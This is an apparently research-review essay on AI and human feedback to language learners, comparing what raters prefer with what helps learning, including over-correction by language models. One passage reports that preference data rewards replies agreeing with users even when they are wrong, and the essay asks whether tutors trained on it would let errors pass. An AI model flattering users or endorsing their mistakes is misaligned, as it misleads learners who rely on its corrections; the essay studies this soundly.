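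Longer feedback doesn't always get higher ratings. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants and a language model and found only a mild link between length and quality scores. The teaching assistant who wrote the most scored below the model, while one who wrote fairly short feedback scored near the top. Students may also value brevity more than instructors do. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), one group of students preferred feedback from a small language model (61%) to feedback from a person (24%) or a large model (15%). Students generally found the small model's feedback clearer and easier to follow.

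In an experiment by Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), *AI, Expert or Peer?*, 273 German student teachers each received one of 30 comments on a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson. They rated the comment, then rewrote the goal with the comment still on the screen. They rated comments with a more positive tone as fairer and more useful, but tone was not linked to how many of the suggestions they used. Better advice was linked to both higher ratings and more suggestions used. When the researchers controlled for the quality of the advice, students' opinions of a comment did not predict how much of it they used.

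That is the clearest sign here that the feedback people like can differ from the feedback they use. But the students revised with the suggestions still on the screen, so the result doesn't show that they would write a better goal next time. The comments also differed in many ways besides tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding "Nice try!" to a correction. There is still no good evidence on whether praise makes raters overlook weak advice to language learners, most of whom say they want friendly correction.

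Raters' preference for agreement with the user would be a more serious problem if it led them to prefer tutors that let errors pass. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three general datasets, using a language model to score how strongly each reply supported the user's claim. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful reply, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more supportive reply was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less supportive one. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compared four replies at a time.

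Part of this preference is harmless, because users are often right. It is more worrying when the user is wrong, and in those cases the results differ between datasets. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that differences in how the projects recruited and instructed annotators may explain such contrasts. None of these comparisons involved a learner's grammar. A learner who writes "Yesterday I go" isn't making a claim that a tutor could endorse, so the nearest equivalent would be a reply that praises the sentence or continues the conversation without correcting it. No study here measured how raters respond to such replies.

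The choice of replies can also hide what people prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the project that produced Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to give replies reflecting similar values, even when people's values differ widely. If every option is alike, annotators can't express a preference for anything else. Similarly, most of Coyne and colleagues' systems almost never gave hints. A developer who asked annotators to choose between two comments from these systems would nearly always be offering two direct corrections, and could collect thousands of votes without learning whether anyone prefers a hint.

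### What each set of judgements rewards

Some of the evidence on length and praise comes from feedback to learners, but those learners were writing in their native language or training as teachers, or the feedback wasn't about language errors. The table lists the judgements next to the closest findings on language learning. The numbers are how much better learners did on average with correction than without it, and the scales for speech and writing differ slightly.

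| Source of the judgements | What tends to earn a high rating | Nearest finding on language learning | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues, human rankings | Accurate replies that withhold the answer | Spoken prompts 0.83, explicit correction 0.84, recasts 0.53 | Replies to language errors; any test of learning |
| Seo and colleagues, automatic pairs | Replies written to five criteria, including encouragement | The same for withholding the answer; nothing on encouragement | Human judgements; real students |
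| Coyne and colleagues | Accurate explanations with a clear way to fix the error, direct or not | Written correction with explanation 0.72, metalinguistic feedback alone 0.50 | Learners' ratings; any test of learning |
| Wang and colleagues | Specific problems, suggestions and ready-made corrections | Direct written correction 0.45, marking the error 0.53 | Later writing by the same students |
| Petukhova and Kochmar | Accuracy, then locating the mistake and guiding the student | Spoken prompts 0.83, but only for forms already taught | Language errors; judgements by teachers or learners |
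| Liu and colleagues | Longer, more detailed comments | Nothing on length; focused written correction 0.70, comprehensive correction 0.34 | Grammar, which the project excluded; revised essays |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | Good advice and a positive tone | Nothing on tone | Language learners; a later task without the comment |
| General chatbot datasets | Longer, well-formatted replies and, in some datasets, agreement | Spoken correction of any kind 0.74 | Replies that ignore or praise a learner's error |

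## Do raters favour more rewriting than a learner can use?

Raters usually prefer a correction that makes a sentence sound natural to one that only fixes the grammar. A tutor trained on their choices might therefore change a lot of wording that wasn't wrong, which researchers call over-correction. It is less clear whether this harms learning, because the few experiments that compare full rewrites with ordinary corrections are small and measure revision rather than learning.

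### One sentence corrected in two ways

A minimal edit makes as few changes as possible, while a fluent rewrite makes the sentence sound as if a native speaker had written it. Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016), in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, illustrate the difference with this sentence:

| Version | Sentence | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | From this scope, social media has shorten our distance. | |
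| Minimal edit | From this scope, social media has shortened our distance. | 1 |
| Fluent rewrite | From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us. | 3 |

The minimal edit changes the original in one place, so the learner can easily see that "has" needs "shortened" after it. The fluent rewrite makes the same correction and two others. From the rewrite alone, the learner can't tell that "shorten" was ungrammatical, while "our distance" was grammatical but unusual. A learner who sees only the minimal edit, though, may keep writing "from this scope".

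Not every extra change is an over-correction, since many teachers would mark "scope" as the wrong word. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of research on correction software, acknowledges that the line between minimal and fluent correction is very hard to draw. It still calls fluent corrections more desirable, a view that became common in the field over the previous decade.

### How fluency became the goal

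Early correction programs looked for particular errors, such as wrong articles and prepositions, to give English learners feedback. In 2014, research teams competed to build programs that corrected every error in a sentence. Sakaguchi and colleagues argued that such programs should rewrite sentences as a proofreader would, and tested whether people prefer the result.

Three experts and 14 crowdworkers corrected the competition's sentences, which came from essays by students in Singapore. They produced one set of corrections by making the fewest changes needed for a grammatical sentence, and another by making any changes needed for the sentence to read as if a native speaker had written it. Other crowdworkers then ranked the versions of 300 sentences. A higher score means a version won more of its comparisons.

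| Version | Changes per sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' fluent rewrite | About 4 | 1.16 |
| Crowdworkers' fluent rewrite | About 7 | 0.98 |
| The competition's own correction | Between 2 and 4 | 0.54 |
| Experts' minimal edit | About 2 | 0.27 |
| Crowdworkers' minimal edit | About 2 | −0.02 |
| Uncorrected sentence | 0 | −2.93 |

The judges clearly preferred the fluent rewrites to the minimal edits, but they did not simply reward more changes, since rewrites with seven changes did no better than those with four. They may partly have been responding to the number of remaining errors, because some minimal edits left errors in place. One crowdworker's version, for example, still began "Some family may feel hurt".

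A year later, *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) introduced a dataset designed to reward fluency. It contains 1,511 sentences from English exam essays, each with four corrections by crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were told that the writer was a learner, and were asked to make the sentence sound natural while keeping as much of it as possible. In a sample of 100 corrections, 69% included a minimal edit and only 25% a more extensive one. People apparently rewrite much less when they know the writer is a learner and have been asked to preserve the original.

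Language models then made fluent rewriting easy. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, asked three native speakers to rank corrections that people and 12 programs had made to the same Singapore essays. The fluent human rewrite came first, GPT-3.5 second and the minimal human edit fifth. These three kept the same order when the judges assessed each change separately. However, the judges counted a change as valid if they would want it in order to improve the text, so an unnecessary improvement could earn credit too.

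More recent evidence points the same way but is very limited. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, had four people compare pairs of corrections. Among pairs where only one correction was a rewrite and most of the judges agreed, the majority chose the rewrite 83.3% of the time. The published percentages imply that this was 10 pairs out of 12, so the true rate could be from about half to nearly all.

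### What the raters were asked

None of these projects asked raters which correction would teach the writer more. Sakaguchi and colleagues asked raters to rank corrections by grammaticality and preserved meaning, and deliberately left "grammaticality" undefined. Kobayashi and colleagues let each judge decide what made a sentence good. In *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text* (2024), annotators chose whichever of two corrections seemed more correct. Crowdworkers in *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) scored the quality of corrections from 0 to 10.

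The raters may not have known that a learner wrote the sentences. Neither Sakaguchi and colleagues nor Kobayashi and colleagues report telling them, although Kobayashi's judges read the surrounding text and could have guessed. The instructions for annotators in *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text* described the original only as incorrectly written English. Two of JFLEG's creators ranked corrections of its sentences and must have known where the sentences came from, but they were comparing programs with a human corrector, not minimal edits with rewrites.

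These rankings are good evidence of which sentence people would rather read, but much weaker evidence of which correction they would choose for a learner. Judgements by annotators who had teaching criteria to follow are better evidence of that choice. A teacher could reasonably prefer to read the fluent version but give a learner the minimal edit. Researchers could cheaply test whether the purpose of the correction changes raters' preferences by showing the same pairs to two groups and telling only one that a learner will study the correction.

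### Why scores disagree about extra changes

Researchers usually score correction programs by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a program's changes that are right, and recall is the share of the errors that it fixes. The most common score, F0.5, combines them but gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Suppose a text contains ten errors. A program that fixes six of them and changes nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, which gives an F0.5 of 0.88. A program that fixes all ten but makes ten needless changes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F0.5 of 0.56. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that a missed error does less harm than a wrong correction, and that learners in particular should receive as little incorrect feedback as possible.

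The weakness of this score is that it counts a change as right only if it matches a correction someone wrote in advance. If that person changed only "shorten", a program that also replaces "scope" with "perspective" loses as much precision as one that adds a new error. ERRANT, a tool that works this way, ranked the fluent human rewrite last of 14 versions of the Singapore essays and GPT-3.5 twelfth, although people had ranked them first and second.

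Scores that agree better with human judgements have the opposite weakness. Ryu and colleagues trained a reward model called SURE to score a correction by comparing it with the original sentence. SURE ranked the same two versions first and second. It learned from the judgements of three language models, which were told that the amount of editing was not a criterion. Its training also covered whether each known error had been fixed, but not whether correct wording had been left alone. A needless change may therefore not lower the score if the sentence still reads well and keeps its meaning.

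In the judgements used to train SURE, rewrites beat minimal edits only narrowly, by 601 to 560. But across all 2,400 pairs, the winner was the more fluent version 91% of the time and the version more faithful to the learner's meaning only 53% of the time. Some of the faithfulness labels mean little, because the judges had to choose even when two versions were equally faithful. Even so, training on such pairs is likely to push a model much more towards rewarding fluency than faithfulness.

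Adding rewrites to the training data raised SURE's agreement with people by about two percentage points when a rewrite was compared with a conventional correction, but lowered it by two to four points when both corrections were conventional. A developer who wants a tutor to make small, accurate corrections needs a score that works well for comparing conventional corrections.

### Why language models over-correct, and how to restrain them

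Language models often rewrite correct wording even when asked only to fix errors. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) suggests that this comes from their training. Early training rewards models for predicting likely text, and later training to follow instructions gives them more freedom in wording. A model will therefore tend to replace a learner's phrase that is correct but unlikely. Training on raters' preferences could add to the problem, though these studies did not test that.

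The tendency to rewrite also has an advantage. Annotators in *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (2023) found that ChatGPT left fewer errors uncorrected than the other systems. Restraining a model's rewriting usually causes it to miss more errors, as three methods show.

Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, which means they trained it further on chosen examples. They added many sentences that needed no correction so that the model would also learn when to leave text alone. For instance, they paired "Alice have a cat" with "Alice has a cat", and also paired the correct sentence with itself.

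In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) left the model unchanged. They had it correct each sentence eight times and kept only the changes that appeared in enough versions. The idea is that a grammatical error has few possible corrections, so the same one keeps appearing, while stylistic changes vary. All eight versions of the example sentence might contain "shortened", while some replace "scope" with "perspective" and others with "point of view". "Scope" could then stay, even though it was the wrong word.

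The third method is to tell the model to make minimal edits. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested this on seven models. The table shows results for each method on standard test texts written mostly by learners. The rows use different models and texts, so they show what each method changed but not which method is best.

| Method and model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
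|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with added correct sentences instead of only sentences with errors, Gemma 2 | 61% → 71% | 59% → 53% | 0.60 → 0.67 |
| Voting over eight versions, Llama 3.1 | 52% → 67% | 62% → 52% | 0.54 → 0.63 |
| Voting over eight versions, Qwen3 | 55% → 74% | 63% → 54% | 0.56 → 0.69 |
| Instructions to make minimal edits, Qwen3 | 45% → 56% | 47% → 28% | 0.46 → 0.47 |

Every method made the changes more precise but left more errors uncorrected. That may be acceptable for a learner, since correcting only a few types of error seems to work at least as well as correcting all of them. It would be worse if the missed errors were the ones the lesson was about, but F0.5 doesn't measure that.

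Researchers disagree about whether instructions alone can stop a model from over-correcting. CASS's *When Less is More*, a post from a corpus linguistics centre at Lancaster University, describes an experiment by Sumner and Dillon (2026) with 1,000 short essays by Korean learners. However carefully they worded their instructions, the model kept reverting to over-correction. Fine-tuning worked much better, and about 500 examples, a number a school could plausibly produce, gave most of the benefit.

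Karpo and Chernodub's results suggest that this conclusion depends on the model and the instructions. Recent models still over-corrected when told only to fix the errors. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro was given refined instructions and several sentences to correct at once, it reached an F0.5 of 0.783, almost matching the best single fine-tuned model's 0.787. Refining the instructions took repeated testing against thousands of sentences that people had already corrected. A teacher would therefore need corrected examples for either approach, though probably fewer for fine-tuning.

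### What learners do with a rewrite

The Lancaster post argues that rewrites teach less because learners may not notice the error among the other changes. Spoken recasts have a similar weakness, although a learner can study a written rewrite for longer.

Sachs and Polio (2007), in *Learners' Uses of Two Types of Written Feedback*, compared error corrections with reformulations, in which someone rewrites the learner's sentences to sound more native-like while keeping the meaning. Learners wrote a composition, compared it with the corrected or reformulated version, and then revised it. In the first experiment, 15 adults learning English tried both kinds of feedback. They also studied reformulations while saying their thoughts aloud, so that the researchers could see what they noticed. They revised more accurately after error corrections than after reformulations.

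That result supports the worry about rewrites, but it concerns revision rather than new writing. Later studies have the same limitation. Santos, López-Serrano and Manchón counted how many corrections eight secondary school learners noticed and how many accurate changes they made when revising their original texts. In *Feedback on EFL Learners' Writing*, 14 adults with low or intermediate English responded more positively to reformulations than to corrections. Learners may like rewrites too, even if they find them harder to use.

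The conflict between what raters prefer and what helps people learn is an inference, because the raters and the learners saw different texts and none of these studies tested the learners' later writing. The case for small corrections is somewhat stronger than the case against rewrites, since several experiments have found that directly correcting errors improves new writing. No comparable result exists for fluent rewrites.

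### When a learner may need the rewrite

Minimal edits can't help learners with structures they avoid. Someone who never writes "I would go" makes no mistakes with "would", so there is nothing to correct. This matters most for advanced writers, who may make few errors but still sound unnatural, so teachers have used reformulation with them.

*Accurate but Natural?* (Woollaston, Flanagan and Ogata, 2026) used rewrites to look for such gaps in 3,830 short texts by 120 Japanese junior high school students. A language model produced one version of each text with only the errors fixed and another in natural English. The students' texts had fewer "-ing" forms and fewer uses of hypothetical "would" than the natural versions, and more simple present verbs and uses of "can". A teacher could plan lessons around these differences, though some may reflect the language model's style rather than how native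 speakers write.

The same texts show why a rewrite may be hard for a beginner to use. The average sentence grew from about 8 words in the corrected versions to 14 in the natural ones. One student wrote about breaking a pair of glasses, being scolded and reflecting on it. In the rewrite, the student's mother "gave me a real earful" and the student promised to be more careful, though the original mentioned no promise. Woollaston and colleagues analysed these versions but did not test them as feedback.

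A tutor could show the minimal edit first, with the error marked, and then offer a more idiomatic version as an alternative, so that the learner would know which change was necessary. This seems a sensible compromise, particularly for advanced learners, but it would need testing on learners' new writing.

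## What happens when language learners' ratings are checked against other measures?

Learners tend to speak well of AI feedback. For example, *ChatGPT as an automated writing evaluation tool* (Ding, Zou and Kohnke, 2025) found that students liked the feedback, especially for correcting grammar and enriching vocabulary. Several recent projects have collected such opinions along with another measure to check them against, such as teachers' scores for the same comments, a grammar test or marks for a revised essay. Very few have looked at what the learners later wrote without help.

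### Likes, dislikes and teachers' scores

The largest comparison comes from a compulsory online English course for second-year university students. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, collected 20,255 drafts from 1,899 students, 1,701 of them at an intermediate level (B1 on the European scale). The students wrote seven graded essays of 200 to 250 words and could submit up to three drafts of each. After each draft, they could open a screen that highlighted their errors and gave two short notes on each one, "What's wrong" and "What to do". They had to make any changes themselves, and could rate each comment with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

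Three systems wrote the comments, and students switched systems between essays. In all three, the language model GPT-4o first corrected the draft. The template system then filled in ready-made sentences for each type of error. The simple system had GPT-4o compare the original and corrected sentences and explain the differences. The atomic edit system split the correction into its smallest separate changes and commented on each one.

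Four English teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, scored 581 of the comments on nearly the same rubric as in the team's 2025 project. About half were comments that students had viewed or rated. The other half were a sample balanced across the systems and proficiency levels, and the teachers' figures below come from that half.

| System | Teachers' overall score (out of 5) | Comments that explained what was wrong and why | Student ratings | Dislikes |
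|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 3.14 | 28% | 261 | 26 (10.0%) |
| Simple | 4.51 | 99% | 168 | 8 (4.8%) |
| Atomic edit | 4.36 | 98% | 159 | 11 (6.9%) |

Students' ratings were only weakly related to teachers' scores for the same comments. The teachers gave an average of 4.12 to comments that students liked, 3.83 to those they disliked, and 4.04 to those they viewed but did not rate. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.0625). The teachers' yes-or-no answers, such as whether a comment was factually correct, were not significantly related to likes or dislikes either.

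Coyne and colleagues reasonably conclude that teachers' scores alone may miss what learners find helpful. They also conclude that teachers' and students' ratings capture fundamentally different things, but their results don't establish this. If students' likes were unrelated to teachers' scores, chance would produce a gap this large in about one in 16 studies. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the two are related, so it can't show that they are unrelated.

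The comparison also had little chance of detecting a modest link. Students liked more than 92% of the comments they rated, which left only 45 dislikes. Even if the teachers had scored all 45, the comparison would have reliably detected only a gap of about half a standard deviation or more. The teachers also often disagreed with each other, and their agreement on overall quality was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each score came from a single teacher, this disagreement would make a real link with students' opinions look about a third weaker than it was.

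Coyne and colleagues suspect that some of this disagreement comes from real differences in teaching philosophy, because teachers who reviewed their scores often stood by them and gave reasons. They may be right, but students' ratings can't closely match teachers' ratings when the teachers disagree with each other.

Teachers and students agreed that the template system was the worst. Teachers gave it the lowest scores, and students gave it the highest share of dislikes. The evidence from students is weak, since differences in dislikes this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Still, the agreement doesn't support the idea that the two groups were judging entirely different things.

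Teachers and students differed more clearly in how much they minded that most of the template system's comments did not explain the error. Teachers scored the system's comments more than a point lower than the others, probably because of the missing explanations. Students liked 90% of the template comments they rated. When they gave a reason for disliking one, it was always that the comment was wrong or highlighted the wrong words, never that it lacked an explanation.

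Students may therefore click "like" when a correction seems right, whether or not it explains anything. This need not conflict with Liu and Wu's survey, in which students most often chose feedback that gave both the right form and an explanation. Those students saw the options side by side, while students in the online course saw one comment at a time and might not have missed an explanation they had never been given. A developer who relied on likes could then conclude that explanations don't matter to students, although research on written correction gives some reason to include them.

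The likes also came from a small and unusually active group. Roughly two thirds of the ratings came from 71 students. About half of the students never opened the grammar feedback, and the class as a whole viewed 13% of the comments and rated about 3% of the ones it viewed. A student who found the comments useless could stop opening them without ever recording a dislike, so the 92% is a poor estimate of how many students were satisfied.

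None of this shows whether students or teachers were better at recognising comments that help students learn. Coyne and colleagues gave no tests before and after the course and had no comparison group, so they did not report learning gains. A final test alone would not have answered the question, because every student had used more than one system. But each student completed about six essays, so the researchers could check whether a type of error became rarer after a comment the student liked. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because keen students might improve anyway, but it would compare ratings with later writing.

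### Correction during or after a conversation

In surveys, students were often keener than teachers on immediate correction. Kamelabad, Turano and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot*, tested how the timing of corrections affected both students' opinions and their grammar. They enrolled 66 university students, nearly all of them Czech speakers studying computing or business. Each student had 12 written conversations over four weeks with a chatbot tutor that used a GPT-3 model from 2022. Of the 54 who completed the experiment, 24 received corrections during the conversation and 30 received them in a report straight afterwards.

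Kamelabad and colleagues kept the corrections the same for both groups. The chatbot corrected only the first error in each message. It randomly showed the corrected sentence, marked the wrong word or did both. The report appeared as soon as the conversation ended, so the experiment can't show what happens when correction comes days later.

After the last conversation, each student saw 25 sentences from their own messages, about 15 of which contained errors, and tried to correct them. Students who had received immediate correction fixed 3.14 errors on average, and those who had received delayed correction fixed 2.18, an effect size of 0.37. Kamelabad and colleagues report a p-value of 0.092, which appears to come from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.18. The difference is not significant in either test.

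Timing could still make a difference despite that result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about half an error in favour of delayed correction to 2.4 errors in favour of immediate correction. As an effect size, that is roughly −0.2 to 0.9, which includes both no effect and a large one. If the true effect were 0.37, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take around 115 students in each group. The experiment does make it unlikely that delayed correction was much better on this test. Kamelabad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect subtle differences in grammar.

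The test scores also can't show how much anyone learned, because the study had no grammar test beforehand and no group that went without correction. Kamelabad and colleagues argue that the students' original errors act as a kind of pre-test, since someone who makes an error presumably doesn't know the right form. But people make slips in forms they know, especially in a quick chat. The test also had students correct single sentences, which is easier than avoiding the same errors in a new conversation.

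The evidence that immediate correction improved the experience is weaker than it seems. It comes from a score that averages students' rating of how effective chatbots are for language education with their ranking of chatbots among seven learning tools, including books and games. The score measures students' opinion of chatbots in general, and only indirectly their opinion of the corrections. The two groups began with similar scores. Afterwards, the immediate group averaged 3.65 out of 7 and the delayed group 3.08, an effect size of 0.56 (p = 0.0495). However, three students left the immediate group after nine or more conversations, and if they disliked the interruptions, their absence would have raised the group's average.

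The effects on learners' opinions and on their learning both favoured immediate correction, and the difference between the two (0.56 and 0.37) could easily be chance. The effect on opinions was only just statistically significant and the effect on learning was not, but that doesn't show that opinions and learning diverged.

When asked whether they had learned any English from the chatbot, 39 of the 54 students (72%) said yes. But Kamelabad and colleagues modelled the number of errors in each conversation and found no significant change from session to session. The students may have overestimated how much they had learned. They may also have learned vocabulary or gained confidence, which a count of grammar errors would miss. The topic also changed every week, which makes the counts less reliable.

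### Ratings and revised essays

Trials of AI feedback on writing more often have students revise the same essay with the comments in front of them. *The impact of generative AI on essay revisions and student engagement* (Lo, Wong and Chan, 2025) describes a trial of this kind with 1,102 first-year students in Hong Kong. The students spent 30 minutes writing about whether young children should be banned from using tablets and smartphones. Then 411 of them, chosen at random, received up to 500 words of comments on their own essay from ChatGPT, while the other 691 received a sheet of general advice that a teacher had written in advance. Everyone had five minutes to prepare and 20 minutes to revise.

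*AI or Peer Feedback*, Mahmood's master's dissertation at Oxford, describes a much smaller trial with 36 women training to be teachers in Karachi. Each wrote an essay and commented on another student's. They then had 40 minutes to revise their own essays with comments from ChatGPT, comments from another student, or only a reminder to look for improvements. Mahmood marked both drafts out of 54 without knowing which came first or what feedback the writer had received.

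| Trial | Feedback | Students | Average gain from first to revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | ChatGPT's comments | 411 | 8.3 marks |
| Hong Kong | General advice sheet | 691 | 4.9 marks |
| Karachi | ChatGPT's comments | 12 | 5.0 marks |
| Karachi | Another student's comments | 11 | 3.9 marks |
| Karachi | No comments | 13 | 2.9 marks |

Every group improved, including the Karachi students who received no comments, so part of each gain comes simply from having a second try.

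In Hong Kong, the students with the better revisions also gave more favourable ratings. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who received ChatGPT's comments rated their motivation to revise at 5.1 on average, compared with 3.4 for those with the advice sheet. They also felt more engaged (5.0 against 4.0), but not significantly more positive. Lo and colleagues summarise a similar trial by Meyer and colleagues with 459 secondary school learners of English. Students who received feedback from a language model improved their texts more than those who did not, and reported moderately higher motivation and more positive emotions.

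Lo and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.9 between individual students' motivation and their improvement. That would make a questionnaire answer an almost perfect guide to how much a student's essay had improved, which seems implausible. The significance tests also appear to include only about 230 students instead of 1,102, and the control group's gain is given as 4.5 marks in one place and 4.9 in another. I trust the direction of the main result more than its size.

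Even an accurate correlation would not show that motivation caused the improvement, because students answered the questionnaire after revising. Seeing their essay improve may have made some students more motivated. The trial compared specific comments with general advice, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's comments are better than a teacher's on the same essay, or which type of correction students should receive.

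Lo and colleagues interviewed 18 of the students who had received ChatGPT's comments, and some distinguished between improving an essay and learning. One found the comments good for improving the essay but added, "I don't know how much I actually learnt". Another expected to do little more than correct things. But a third said the comments had changed how they checked their work. All three could be right about themselves, but none of the students wrote another essay that could confirm it.

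In Karachi, the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.58), but there were too few students to conclude much from this. The interval for the effect of ChatGPT's comments, compared with no comments, runs from about two marks worse to six marks better. Less proficient students who received ChatGPT's comments seemed to gain more in mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation. But this was the only significant result among nine similar checks, and it involved only 12 students, so it may well be due to chance.

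Mahmood did not tell the students where their feedback had come from, but 32 of the 36 guessed correctly. They recognised ChatGPT's comments by their detail and accuracy, and other students' comments partly by their friendly, natural language. Mahmood asked the students to explain their guesses, so their answers describe how the comments seemed to differ but don't show which kind they preferred.

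Averages from repeated revisions can also mislead. In *The Brand War* (2026), a writing game for learners of English, 19 students received AI feedback and could revise and resubmit their texts. Their average score rose from about 66 on the first attempt to about 80 on the fourth and fifth. But only three students made that many attempts, and they were the ones who gained the most. Across all 19, the average gain from first to last attempt was 3.7 points. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, so higher scores may partly reflect revisions that suited its scoring biases rather than better writing.

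### Does the improvement carry over?

Akiyama (2016), in *Learner beliefs and corrective feedback in telecollaboration*, found that learners respond better in the moment to the kind of correction they like. But immediate responses are weak evidence of learning, and these came from only six pairs of American and Japanese students, who practised each other's languages over Skype for 14 weeks. By the end, most of the students surveyed preferred to give and receive correction through recasts, which they found quick, unintrusive and easy to provide.

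In *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue*, Hyland (2025) asks whether AI feedback produces better writers or only better texts, much as Truscott asked about teachers' corrections. Hyland cites Stevenson and Phakiti (2019), who found that second language students using automated feedback made fewer errors from one draft to the next but did not improve on new tasks. That finding predates ChatGPT, so it may not apply to the fuller explanations language models can now give. Hyland thinks corrections of surface errors are unlikely to have lasting effects unless students think about and understand them.

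In an experiment that Hyland summarises, Escalante and colleagues (2023) gave one group of students AI feedback on their writing and another group feedback from a human tutor over a six-week course. The two groups ended with similar results. A separate group received both kinds of feedback every week and split about evenly over which they preferred.

Neither source of feedback came out ahead in preferences or outcomes. But the students who stated a preference were not the ones whose outcomes the researchers compared, so the experiment can't show whether people learn more from the source they prefer. The students' reasons also suggest that they wanted different things. Those who chose the tutor liked being able to ask questions and practise speaking, which a writing test wouldn't measure, while those who chose AI feedback mentioned its clarity, consistency and detail.

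*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) reports the clearest case of essays improving without significantly more learning. In this randomised trial with four groups, students who used ChatGPT improved their essays more than the other groups did, including one supported by a human expert. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much knowledge they gained or how well they could apply it elsewhere. ChatGPT also did not significantly raise students' intrinsic motivation, whereas in Hong Kong its comments were associated with higher motivation.

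The researchers warn that relying on AI may improve short-term performance while skills stagnate in the long term. Their results are a good reason not to treat essay scores as a measure of learning, but they don't show that skills stagnate, which would take longer to observe. The tests also measured knowledge rather than grammatical accuracy, so they don't show whether correcting a learner's verb endings has a lasting effect.

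A trial like the one in Hong Kong could answer much of this by having students write another essay a few weeks later without any comments. The Hong Kong trial already had random assignment, more than a thousand students and a questionnaire for all of them. With the later essay, the researchers could have checked whether the students who rated the feedback highly also went on to write better English.

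## Do ratings and learning part ways in other subjects, and why?

Several studies in physics, programming, mathematics and exam preparation have recorded both what people thought of the teaching and how well students did afterwards. None tested second-language corrections, so they can't settle whether raters prefer the ones that best help people learn, but they help explain when a rating is likely to mislead.

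### A class that felt worse and taught more

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) found that physics students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. In week 12 of two introductory courses at Harvard, they randomly split each course's students between two rooms for two class meetings. In the first meeting, on static equilibrium (the balance of forces on an object at rest), one room had an active class and the other a lecture. In the second, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods, so all 149 students experienced both.

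Both classes used the same handouts, slides and solutions. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups, with the instructor walking around to help, before the instructor explained the solution. In the lecture, the instructor solved the same problems straight away. At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test. The test's author had not seen the teaching materials.

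Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active classes than after the lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. After the lectures, they also agreed more strongly that they would like all their physics classes taught that way, so a university that relied on their ratings would have chosen the less effective method.

The two classes differed roughly as an explicit correction differs from a prompt, so raters might undervalue prompts for the same reason these students undervalued the active class.

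The effect is unlikely to be the same size for corrective feedback, though. Working on hard physics problems for most of a class takes far more effort than answering a prompt like "Yesterday I…?", and the lecturers in this experiment tried to be as fluent as possible, which probably widened the gap in ratings. The active students also always saw the full solution afterwards, whereas a language learner who can't answer a prompt may never hear the right form. The test came straight after the class, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage lasted.

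Deslauriers and colleagues describe the feeling of learning and actual learning as negatively correlated. Their main result concerns the averages for the two methods, so it doesn't show that the students who felt they had learned most had learned least. The averages matter more for preference data anyway, because raters compare two responses to the same learner, not two learners.

### Why effort can feel like failure

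The students probably misjudged their learning partly because a fluent explanation is easy to follow, and people tend to take that ease as a sign that they are learning. Deslauriers and colleagues cite an experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who watched the fluent lecturer expected to remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

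The physics students seem to have made a similar mistake. Those who called the instructor effective rated their own learning about half a standard deviation higher, and once the researchers controlled for this opinion, whether the class was active or a lecture made no difference to those ratings. This is weaker evidence for fluency than it may seem, because "the instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" are nearly the same opinion. But in interviews, students said that by "effective" they mainly meant clear, organised and smooth.

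Effort is probably another cause. The researchers interviewed 17 students, of whom 15 found the active classes disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Ten also worried that nobody would correct the mistakes they made in the active class, a concern many language learners would share.

The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder or slower but improve later performance. Examples include spreading practice over several days and trying to recall an answer before looking it up. Learners who judge a method by how well practice is going will tend to underrate these conditions. If prompts work by making learners retrieve a form, they are also a desirable difficulty.

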